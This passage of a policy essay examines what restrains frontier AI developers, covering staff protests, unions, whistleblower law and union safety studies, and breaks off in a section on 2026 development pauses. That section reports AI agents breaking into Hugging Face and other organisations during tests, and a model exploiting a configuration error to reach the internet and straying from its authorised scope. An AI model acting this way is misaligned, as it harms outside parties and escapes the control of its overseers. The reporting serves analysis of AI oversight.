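An engineer who works on a frontier model may know about a skipped test long before a customer or regulator does. The engineer is also hard to replace, because few people know how to train such a model and a newcomer has to learn systems that may be obsolete within months. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $3.2 million for each of its 5,300 employees, which gives some idea of what losing a team could cost.

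Suppose employees demand the extra month of testing, which costs a developer $210 million in a close race, and threaten a two-month strike if it refuses. Each lost month lets a rival win customers worth $200 million in profit, so the strike would cost $400 million. The developer should agree if it thinks the chance of a strike is above about 53 percent. The same race that gives it a reason to skip the tests also makes a strike more expensive.

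Resignations can also hurt a developer, especially if the people who leave join a rival. Whether this benefits the public depends on what the rival has them do. In 2021 several senior employees who had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic. Its safety framework later scored higher than any other in the study by Stelling and colleagues, but Anthropic also became another fast competitor in the AI race.

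### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it in 2018 and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would let the contract lapse the following year and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind researcher as saying that staff win such disputes by making a controversial project more trouble than it is worth. That was easy with Maven because the contract was small relative to the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google's cloud chief told staff that it was worth $9 million, which Alphabet took in about every 35 minutes in 2018. Leaked emails put the possible value at up to $250 million a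 year, but even that was less than 0.2 percent of Alphabet's revenue.

Staff protests also led Google to drop a search project in China, according to Daily Maverick's *Google Protest Leader Meredith Whittaker Is Leaving the Company* (2019). Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, said her manager had told her to abandon her work on AI ethics after she helped organise a walkout. Google denied retaliating against her.

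The Maven programme continued despite the employees' victory. The data company Palantir took over Google's part, as Lovely points out in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. The system has reportedly helped to select targets in the Iran war (Computer Weekly, *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*). Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

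### OpenAI's staff and its board

OpenAI's employees showed much greater power in November 2023, but they used it against the board that was supposed to restrain the company. This nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and had a duty to the mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. He returned within the week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

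The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, so they had little to lose by leaving. They were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the turmoil put that deal at risk. Many employees may simply have trusted Altman more than a board that hardly explained itself.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's board was trying to prevent unsafe conduct when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI later hired a law firm to review the dismissal and announced in March 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The new board could still dismiss a chief executive, but it knew that most of the staff might leave if it did. A future board that wanted to stop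 a dangerous release would face the same risk if the staff wanted the release to go ahead.

### The freedom to criticise

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed. OpenAI dropped the threat, released most former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. A few people won this dispute because OpenAI would have struggled to defend the practice in public and lost little by ending it.

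A similar clause came to light at Google DeepMind in October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned, published her employment agreement. It barred staff for life from criticising DeepMind. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is looking to amend these clauses, including in existing contracts. Steinhorn's account relies on Liguori and on union supporters, but the company's reaction, as she describes it, resembles OpenAI's. British law already makes such a clause void if it would stop a worker from reporting certain dangers in the proper way, but an employee who doesn't know this may still keep quiet.

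In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for stronger protection for staff who raise concerns, in an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about involved nothing illegal. They wanted developers to let staff criticise them over risks and raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and outside experts. If those routes failed, they wanted employees to be able to go public without punishment.

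Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024 and soon joined Anthropic. He said that safety at OpenAI had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He alerted outsiders to a problem they could not have seen themselves, but when he left, OpenAI lost an experienced safety researcher.

### Google's Pentagon deal

Google's employees tried to repeat their 2018 success in 2026, when the company was negotiating to supply its Gemini models for classified military work. Lovely reports that nearly 1,000 of them joined over 100 OpenAI employees in signing a letter that opposed the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. Google signed the deal later that month. According to Engadget's *Google’s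 Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, the agreements with Google and other suppliers exclude mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but give the companies no right to veto the government's decisions.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, lobbied his managers for months. In The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, he says he persuaded Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. He also sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. By Turner's account, the proposal went to policy staff, who did not address it before Google signed the contract.

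Turner resigned in June. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that Liguori and another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, followed in October. Kirsch argued that current models were not robust enough for military and classified use, which is an objection to careless deployment as well as to the customer. But all three left after the deal, too late to prevent it by resigning.

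Google had also become more willing to punish protests. In 2024 it fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply computing to Israel, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). Lovely puts the number at 50, probably because he includes later dismissals. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of the lab, signed a letter against military contracts, but Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

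### The union drive at DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in London began organising a union in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the lab later voted 98 percent in favour of seeking recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with the union. The vote took place in May according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), but in April according to Engadget. Only union members took part, so the result is weak evidence of what other employees wanted.

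The organisers want Google to stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries and to restore its pledge on weapons. They also want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. Gizmodo reports that they want stronger protection for whistleblowers as well. An ethics body and protected whistleblowers could also help if Google tested a model too little, although the campaign is not about testing.

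Google rejected the request but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state conciliation service (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). The talks produced no agreement. On 12 November the CWU and a second union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot if it finds enough support among the staff. No ballot had taken place by 1 December, but organisers expected one in the coming months.

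The union would represent roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, according to WIRED, as cited in Bot Mutiny. That number is probably more accurate than Steinhorn's 1,200, which seems to count everyone in the London office, because WIRED had seen the application.

The unions need only more yes votes than no votes to win recognition, so if 500 of the 1,000 staff voted, 251 could be enough. Those 251 would have much more trouble stopping Google's work, since about three quarters of the staff would have voted no or not voted. Google also says a union could bargain only over matters such as pay, hours and holiday.

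Organisers have discussed a "research strike", in which staff would keep Gemini running but stop making significant improvements to it. This would do little harm to current customers but would threaten Google's competitive position. No such strike has happened. After Google announced the Pentagon deal, Liguori stopped working by using sick leave and holiday, but she acted alone. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* quotes her as later saying, with regret, "We should have gone on strike this year."

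Unions may find it easier to recruit at AI developers in Britain. Since 30 October, employers that keep refusing to let unions into the workplace can be fined up to £500,000. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that the union Prospect had agreed access with Meta and then with Google, which has more than 7,000 British employees. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI at work, so its success would not necessarily make Google's models safer.

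### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of several AI developers warned in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast to understand or control. They asked the American government to back international work on the technical tools and governance systems "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down later, but did not aim the statement at any employer or ask any developer to slow down now.

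Many of the signatories run the companies concerned, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice-president for AI safety. Some added comments, which are personal and do not commit their companies. Still, so many executives would be unlikely to sign a demand that threatened their own business. A slowdown that binds every developer harms each of them much less than stopping alone would.

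The statement is evidence that people inside the industry are worried, and their companies would find it hard to tell legislators that nobody there wants such a system. But it put no pressure on the developers themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would also like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Adding that request to the statement would have meant asking employers to act.

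### Why some demands succeeded

| Episode | Demand | Support | Threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End a Pentagon contract | About 4,000 signatures | Resignations, about a dozen of them carried out | Google let the contract lapse |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Reinstate Altman | Over 700 of about 770 employees | Leave together for Microsoft | Altman returned |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Freedom to criticise the company | A few former employees | Bad publicity | OpenAI dropped the threat to shares |
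| *A Right to Warn*, 2024 | Protection for those who warn of risks | 13 signatories | None | California later protected some disclosures |
| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Refuse classified work | Over 600 signatures | None stated; a few resigned later | Google signed the deal |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | End military work, create an ethics body | 98 percent of union members who voted | Possible research strike | Undecided in early December |
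| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Government help in preparing to slow AI | 1,171 signatories | None | Executives signed too |

Google's two decisions differed in large part because giving way to its employees risked greater losses the second time. Giving way in 2018 cost the company a small contract and some future military business. By April 2026 the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for keeping two limits on its model, and Anthropic had estimated that the full ban could cost it several billion dollars in a year. Google therefore had to consider what the government might do to it, as well as the value of the contract.

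The 2026 protest was also smaller. It involved 600 people, or about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's workforce, while the 4,000 who signed in 2018 were nearly 5 percent. Employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened their bargaining position, and many had become worried about their own jobs. The Croatian report *Tisuće Googleovih radnika traže zaštitu od otkaza zbog procvata umjetne inteligencije*, in Večernji list, says that more than 4,500 Google employees signed a petition for better protection against layoffs. DeepMind's researchers are in a stronger position, since Steinhorn's sources say that the lab has had no layoffs in years and worries about people leaving.

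Rivals were willing to do the Pentagon's work in both years, so their presence does not explain why Google gave in to its employees only once, but it does limit what employees can achieve by winning. When Google left Maven, the work moved to Palantir. If Google had refused in 2026, the Pentagon could have used models from OpenAI or several other suppliers. If employees instead won a demand for more testing, the tests would make their developer's model safer even if no rival copied them, though a less careful rival might take the lead during the tests.

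OpenAI's staff made the most believable threat. Almost all of them wanted the same thing, they had jobs available elsewhere, and the board could see that their leaving would nearly empty the company. The people who signed the Google letters did not say they would stop work if Google ignored them. Management could expect most of them to stay, and most apparently did.

These are only seven disputes, all of which became public. Employees may have persuaded a developer to delay a model without anyone outside hearing of it. None of the seven was about whether to test a particular model for longer, so there is no direct evidence that staff could win that argument against management.

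### Pay and shares

Developers pay many employees partly in shares, which the employees receive over several years. Suppose a researcher will receive $6 million of shares if she stays for three more years. Resigning in protest costs her that $6 million unless a rival makes up the loss, as rivals often do. Turner wrote that people who leave a top developer usually get a huge bonus by joining another, but he declined an approach from OpenAI and was unemployed a month after leaving. Resigning therefore costs much more for someone who believes that the whole industry is moving too fast, and so won't join a rival, than for someone who objects to one employer.

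Shares also give employees a reason to want a fast release. If skipping the month of tests raised the value of the researcher's $8 million in shares by 1 percent, she would gain $80,000, while most of the possible harm would fall on strangers. So employees may not be independent of the developer even when they disagree with its managers.

The pressure can be especially strong before a company lists on the stock market. Employees can usually sell their shares only when the company permits it, and a public quarrel over safety might delay the listing that would make them rich. After a listing, they typically wait up to six months and can then sell without the company's help. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so some of its staff may find it easier to leave in 2027. Some may also be wealthy enough to retire, in which case the company would lose their skills but they would no longer have influence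 over it.

DeepMind's history shows how well money can persuade people to stay. Lovely recounts that when Google bought the lab in 2014, it accepted a ban on military use and an independent ethics board. The board met once, in 2015. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google two years later, but they stayed after Google raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff.

### If AI does the research

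Lovely argues that AI researchers are near the peak of their power because they are building systems that will replace them. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that this was a reason to unionise now. It is uncertain when researchers will be replaced, but developers clearly hope to automate much of their research. Mowshowitz considers this Anthropic's core plan.

Automation would weaken the two-month strike in the earlier example. If AI agents could keep half of the work going, even a strike that everyone joined would delay the next model by only one month and cost the developer $200 million instead of $400 million. The developer gains $210 million by skipping the tests, so it would accept the strike rather than test the model.

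Partial automation could give employees more leverage for a while. If a few dozen people directed thousands of AI agents, each person would be harder to replace, and the group could organise more easily than a staff of several thousand. But fewer people would also see what the developer was doing. An agent that skips a test, or runs it badly, may leave a record that no employee reads. European officials have already complained that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

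### Divided aims

Employees who fear AI have different concerns. Liguori objects mainly to people using AI in war, and told an interviewer that attention to rogue models lets managers avoid responsibility for their present decisions. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that the world was in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Americans in the industry worried more about the survival of humanity than about military contracts. The two groups could support the same ethics body, but they might not strike for each other's demands.

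Some employees do not want a union. DeepMind says it has listened to both supporters and opponents. In the United States, where most frontier developers are based, only 3.7 percent of workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to unions, according to official figures cited by Steinhorn. Her source said many Anthropic employees trust their chief executive too much to organise against him, though some are interested in organising because they worry about how few people control the company.

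Experts also disagree about how much testing a model needs. OpenAI's staff united behind Sam Altman's return, but it would be harder to unite them behind a claim that a model needs four more weeks of tests, especially if the safety team wanted the delay and the team that built the model did not.

### Protecting people who report danger

An employee can report unsafe conduct without persuading hundreds of colleagues to stop work. California's SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who uses it informed.

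The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 may not cover an engineer who helps train a model but has no responsibility for its risks. Other California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a crime or a breach of regulations, but skipping a month of tests may not be a crime or a breach. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, and objecting to a military contract would not normally count as reporting a catastrophic risk.

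The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further and cover contractors as well as employees across the country. They could report a substantial danger to public safety even if the developer had broken no law, and an employer could not make them sign away these rights.

Employees' reports could make fines much more effective. The EU could fine Anthropic up to about $1.5 billion in 2027. If the European Commission had a 5 percent chance of discovering and punishing a violation, the expected fine would be $75 million, less than the $210 million gained by skipping the tests. If employees' reports raised the chance to 20 percent, the expected fine would be $300 million, and the tests would be worth doing. A report to California would add much less pressure, because the state's maximum penalty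 is $1 million per violation. But California's SB 53 protects employees who report to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and does not mention the Commission. The EU's whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, but a researcher in San Francisco might struggle to use it against an American employer.

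## How do these counterweights differ from a union facing an employer?

A single coal miner has little power over a mine's owner. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that employers could usually live for a year or two without their workers, while many workers could not last a week without wages. But if all the miners strike, the mine produces no coal, and the owner needs an agreement as much as they do.

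Suppose better roof supports would cost a mine $1 million and prevent injuries that its miners would pay $3 million to avoid. The miners threaten a ten-day strike, which would cost the owner $2 million in profit and the miners $1.2 million in wages. The owner should install the supports if it thinks the chance of a strike is above 50 percent. It has reason to believe the threat, because the supports are worth more to the miners than the wages they would lose. If the owner promises the supports but never installs them, the miners will see that they are missing, and the owner will face the same union when the contract expires.

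American labour law requires a union and an employer to bargain with each other. *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces that law, says an employer must bargain in good faith with its employees' union and sign any agreement they reach. The employer may not bypass the union and deal directly with the workers. The union has matching duties, such as meeting at reasonable times and giving the employer relevant information, as the NLRB explains in a second guide. In a case that reached the D.C. Circuit (2024), the board had found that Troutbrook, a hotel company, broke the law by refusing for months to discuss wages, health benefits and pensions.

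The law can make a mine owner discuss roof supports with a union, but it does not make the owner agree to anything. Only about half of the American workplaces where a union wins an election go on to reach a first contract. The owner's reason to buy the supports is still the threat of a strike.

### Do unions make workplaces safer?

The best evidence from mining is *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz 2013), which compared union and non-union mines using data on 2,635 underground coal mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010. After allowing for differences in size, age, productivity, location, mining method and past safety record, the study found that union mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations, and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because there were only 353 of them, 75 at union mines.

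Union mines also reported about 35 percent more of other injuries, such as repetitive strain. Morantz thinks this mostly reflects differences in what miners report. A non-union miner may keep quiet about a bad back for fear of losing his job, while some unions may encourage doubtful claims. Deaths and amputations are hard to hide. The results fit this explanation, since union mines look better the harder an injury is to hide. A study that counted every reported injury would have concluded that unions made mines more dangerous, and several studies of the 1970s did find more injuries at union mines.

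Morantz could not rule out that other differences between the mines affected her results. She had no mine-level data on miners' age, experience or pay. Dangerous mines may be more likely to unionise, which would hide part of a union's benefit. Owners who neglect safety may also be better at keeping unions out, which would exaggerate the benefit. Following the same mine before and after it gained or lost a union would have helped, but only 6 percent of the mines changed status, and about half of those went through some other upheaval around the same time.

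The benefit appeared mainly at larger mines, and for traumatic injuries it appeared only from the late 1990s. Morantz suggests that a union at a small mine may struggle to run an active safety committee. Where the United Mine Workers had such committees, the committees inspected mines themselves and accompanied government inspectors. The union's contract with the coal operators also let the committees shut down a dangerous section of a mine in extreme cases.

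Sojourner and Yang (2020), in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, dealt better with the problem that union workplaces differ from others. Among 31,052 American workplaces that held a union election between 1985 and 2009, they compared those where the union narrowly won with those where it narrowly lost. Johnson's study of OSHA press releases also compared cases on either side of a cutoff.

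Sojourner and Yang estimate that a union victory led to 7.2 more safety inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, an increase of about a quarter of the sample's average. The extra inspections came from complaints rather than the agency's own schedule. A union victory also raised the share of inspections with a union representative present by an estimated 27 percentage points. Inspectors were no more likely to find something wrong, but when they did, they recorded more violations or more serious ones.

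Suspiciously many elections fell just above the 50 percent line, perhaps because employers and unions fight over the closest results in court. Sojourner and Yang's findings were similar without those elections, and the two groups of workplaces had looked alike before the vote.

None of this shows that fewer people got hurt. Sojourner and Yang found no significant effect on injuries, but their records included only a quarter to a third of deaths at work. Sojourner wrote in an earlier report on the same question, *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety* (2014), that either unions had little effect on deaths or the measure was too poor to detect one. Li, Rohlin and Singleton (2018) also compared close elections, using better accident data, and found no effect on accident rates.

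The union's effect may be visible in mining and hard to find elsewhere because the mining regulator is much more active. Federal law requires at least four full inspections of every underground mine each year, while inspectors visited only about 9 in every 1,000 private workplaces in 2014. A miners' committee that reports a bad roof can therefore expect an inspector to come soon. No study has tested this explanation directly.

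### When the union joins the employer

These studies measure injuries to workers. Suppose the mine also has a dam that holds back its waste, and that strengthening it would cost $1 million and spare the village below an expected $3 million of harm. These sums are the same as for the roof supports, but if no miners live in the village, the miners would give up $1.2 million in wages and gain nothing themselves, so the owner can safely ignore a threat to strike over the dam.

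A union may even help the employer resist measures that protect outsiders. Adams and Brock (2004), in *The Bigness Complex*, argued that powerful groups tend to "coalesce" instead of restraining each other. Their main example was the American car industry, where the three big car makers and the United Auto Workers jointly opposed efforts to make cars use less fuel. They also described steel companies and the steelworkers' union campaigning together for protection from imports, which raises steel prices for buyers. They added that team owners and professional athletes had together obtained billions of dollars in public subsidies for their sports.

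Coalescing power requires no payment between the parties, unlike the private deal in which a developer pays a customer to accept an early release. The car makers, for example, did not have to pay the union to oppose fuel rules. If a rule would cost the companies $2 billion in profit and their workers $500 million in wages, both have reason to fight it, even if it would save everyone else $5 billion. A stronger union then makes outsiders worse off, because it adds its members' votes to the companies' money.

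Adams and Brock had criticised alliances between managers and unions since at least 1983, in *Countervailing or Coalescing Power*. They give examples but do not count how often such alliances form. J. William Morrow, reviewing the 1986 edition of their book *The Bigness Complex*, found it well researched but noted that Adams and Brock had "obviously chosen their examples with care".

A union can also back a law that protects the public. In 1999 California limited how many patients a hospital may assign to each nurse. The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored the law over hospitals' opposition. The law was meant to protect patients, but it also gave nurses easier shifts and created more nursing jobs.

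The United Auto Workers helped pay for the first Earth Day in 1970 and supported strict limits on car exhaust. By 1977, after a recession had put many of its members out of work, it was lobbying with the car makers to postpone those limits. Its leaders may have cared just as much about clean air as before, but they now expected the limits to cost members jobs.

Unions do not always gain at outsiders' expense either. Sojourner, Town and colleagues (2012) studied union elections in American nursing homes and found that unionisation reduced staffing without reducing the quality of residents' care, though they found no sign that it improved care.

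Employees of AI developers have joined their managers in supporting restraint as well as resisting it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, executives and staff together asked the government for the means to slow AI development. But they might oppose a rule that held back only their own company.

### What a union may bargain over

American law requires employers to negotiate over wages, hours and other terms of employment, but either side may refuse to discuss anything else, as the Supreme Court explained in *Fibreboard* (1964, reproduced by Leagle). A union also cannot use its bargaining power freely on these optional subjects, because pressing such a demand until talks break down violates labor law, even if the side making it acts in good faith (Open Casebook, *Subjects of Bargaining*).

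An extra month of testing for an AI model is probably an optional subject of bargaining, since it concerns the product and not working conditions. A union could propose it and a developer could agree, but a union that refused to sign any contract without it would risk breaking the law. Testing might not be an optional subject if it put staff in danger.

*Fibreboard* shows that the boundary can move. The company had replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor, and the Court decided that it should have bargained with the union first. In a separate opinion, Justice Potter Stewart cautioned that decisions about a company's basic direction, including whether to invest in labour-saving machinery, should stay with managers. A union at an AI developer might use *Fibreboard* to demand talks before AI agents replaced its members, and the developer would probably quote Stewart in reply. Even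 if the union won that argument, it would not gain a say over what the agents were allowed to do.

Under Britain's *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, as it stood in August 2024, a union can win compulsory recognition from an unwilling employer, but this covers only negotiations on "pay, hours and holidays" unless the two sides agree to add other matters. If the DeepMind union won recognition this way, Google would not have to discuss military contracts, an ethics body or the testing of Gemini. British law also protects strikers only when the dispute is mainly about matters such as employment terms, dismissals or the allocation of work, so a "research strike" over how Google used its models might not be protected.

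Even when the list of bargaining subjects is short, the two sides can disagree about what it covers. Employment Cases Update's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017) describes a dispute at the airline Jet2, which had to recognise the pilots' union "very much against its will". Jet2 accepted only a limited duty to negotiate over rosters, so the union went to court and won on appeal. Rosters decide when pilots fly, so bargaining over them can also keep tired pilots out of the cockpit. Similarly, a limit on working hours at an AI developer could slow a rushed release. Passengers and the public would benefit from such agreements only by chance, because neither side is bargaining for them.

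### The union and the four counterparties compared

| | Who bears the harm? | What can it withhold? | Is there a duty to deal? | How easily can the two sides part? | What can it see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miners' union | Its own members | All work, or work in one dangerous section | Yes, on both sides, over employment terms | Hard for miners; owners can close a mine or open a non-union one | The mine, on every shift |
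| Regulator | The public, with almost none falling on officials | Permission, where the law requires it | The developer must obey; the regulator must follow legal procedure | The regulator cannot leave; the developer can, by giving up the market | What it inspects and what the developer reports |
| Insurer | Itself, up to the policy's limit | Cover | None, unless insurance is compulsory | Easily, when the policy ends | The system it tests before selling cover |
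| Large customer | Itself, when a fault affects its own business | Orders | Only what the contract requires | Depends on the cost of switching models | Mostly the finished model |
| AI employees acting together | Mostly strangers | Their work and skills | None without a recognised union | Easily, for those whom rivals want | Their own part of the work, often before release |

### Who gets hurt

Miners have a selfish reason to care about a mine's roof, because it could fall on them. Employees of an AI developer would usually bear only a tiny share of a disaster, so they mostly need to be idealists to care about preventing one. Suppose the cost of the $50 billion disaster in the testing example fell evenly on about 340 million Americans. Anthropic's 5,300 employees would together bear about $780,000 of it. Skipping the extra month of tests adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of that disaster, so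 the expected cost to all of them combined is about $780.

Concern for strangers can still be strong enough to make people resign, as several researchers at Google and OpenAI did. It also extends to people whom an ordinary union has no reason to protect. But employees differ in how much they care about strangers, and new recruits may care less, whereas miners want a safe mine for their own protection even if they care about nobody else.

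Insurers and customers resemble the union in one respect, because they bear some losses themselves. But an insurer is concerned only with losses up to its policy limit, and a customer only with losses to its own business.

A regulator has a duty to the public, so it can demand a stronger dam as readily as stronger roof supports. But an inspector does not have to work under a bad roof he overlooks. His agency may never find out that he was careless, and the villagers cannot remove him the way union members can vote out a leader who ignores their safety. Regulators therefore need some other reason to be diligent, such as professional pride, supervision by legislators or fear of blame after an accident. The FAA had a duty to airline passengers and still let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash.

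### What each can hold back

A miners' committee that closes a dangerous section of a mine imposes a small penalty aimed at the danger. If the mine has ten equal sections, the owner loses about a tenth of its output until the section is safe. The miners can sustain this much more easily than a full strike, so the owner has more reason to believe they will do it. The committee can also act before anyone gets hurt.

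A regulator that can block one new model has a similar tool, but the American states have not given themselves that power. Customers can do something similar by refusing an upgrade, though they rarely know whether it needs more tests. Insurers currently have little to withhold. Employees could refuse to work on one model while keeping the others running, but without a contract like the miners', their employer could treat the refusal as a breach of their duties.

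Employees of AI developers have one advantage over the workers Smith described. Many have enough savings to live for months without pay, while their employer may lose customers to a rival every week of a strike. They could win a long strike that would have ruined a miner, if enough of them wanted the same thing.

### Who can walk away

A miner who leaves may have to move house to find similar work, so he is often better off staying and pressing for repairs. An insurer that finds a mine too dangerous can stop covering it. That protects the insurer, but the mine is still dangerous and the insurer no longer inspects it. An insurer can likewise drop an AI developer, which can then carry on unsafely with less scrutiny unless the law makes insurance compulsory.

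The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people dissatisfied with an organisation can leave or complain, and that complaints may weaken when leaving is easy, because those who care most about quality are often the first to go. This fits the safety researchers who left OpenAI and Google, but it fits OpenAI's 2023 crisis less well, since the staff won by threatening to leave. Employees seem to gain influence by threatening to leave as a group, but to lose it if they leave one at a time.

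Employers can also leave the relationship. The share of American underground coal mines with a union fell from 18.4 percent in 1993 to 8.9 percent in 2010. Mines also opened and closed often, and of the 949 working in early 1993, only 4 percent were still working at the end of 2010. Many mines therefore lacked the long relationship in which a union and an employer learn to keep their promises, and many small ones may have closed before a safety committee could do much.

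A regulator comes closest to the union here, because it has to keep dealing with the developer and can remember a broken promise.

### What each can see

Miners see the roof every day and can recognize a bad one, but an AI engineer may see that a colleague skipped a test without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

Sojourner and Yang's results suggest that workers' observations can help a regulator even when the workers have little power. A union victory brought more inspections because people at the workplace complained, and their representative could then show the inspector where to look. The European Commission could use the same kind of help, but an AI engineer who offered it would usually have no union representative to make the complaint or accompany the inspector.

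## What led developers to pause work in 2026?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each stopped or delayed some work on their most capable models. No regulator, insurer or union had ordered them to. The pauses are the most direct evidence of what restrains a frontier developer, but several possible causes occurred within a few weeks of each other.

### Three incidents

In mid-July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a security test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day its investigators realised that their agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July.

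After that announcement, Anthropic discovered that its models had also got into outside systems during tests, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three organisations, in tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that these models had not technically escaped, because Anthropic had mistakenly given them internet access.

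On 20 September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

### What stopped, and for how long

| Date | What stopped | How long | Reason given | Who had acted before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From about 20 July | OpenAI's use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | OpenAI restored it in stages | To secure those systems | Hugging Face had announced the break-in |
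| After the July breach, announced 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | To improve security and monitoring | Hugging Face |
| After the July breach | OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | To get stronger evidence that its models behave as intended | Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Release began 3 September | Astra might have "critical" hacking ability | The White House had briefed companies on a plan to review models |
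| Disclosed 31 August | Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | To improve alignment and security | Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed the July breach |
| Disclosed by 15 September | Release of a Meta Muse model | Not established | Safety and security concerns | Not established |
| 20 September | OpenAI's training of its most capable models, and their use with tools | 11 days | A model had reached the internet | The Federal Trade Commission was examining the industry |
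| Reported 28 September | Planned October release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | In tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The same inquiry |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it make many attempts at a task and learn from the scores it receives. Most of the dates for OpenAI come from two of its own posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its halts in a post on 31 August, and ETV Bharat reported Mark Zuckerberg's remarks about Meta's delay. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised.

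All of these pauses were partial. During the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on products for customers. Axios wrote that month that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

### Did the companies follow their own rules?

OpenAI's safety framework, first published in 2023, required the company to slow development of any model that reached the framework's "critical" level until the right safeguards were in place. A company following such a rule should stop work when its tests show the danger, whether or not outsiders are watching, and should stop work only on the model concerned.

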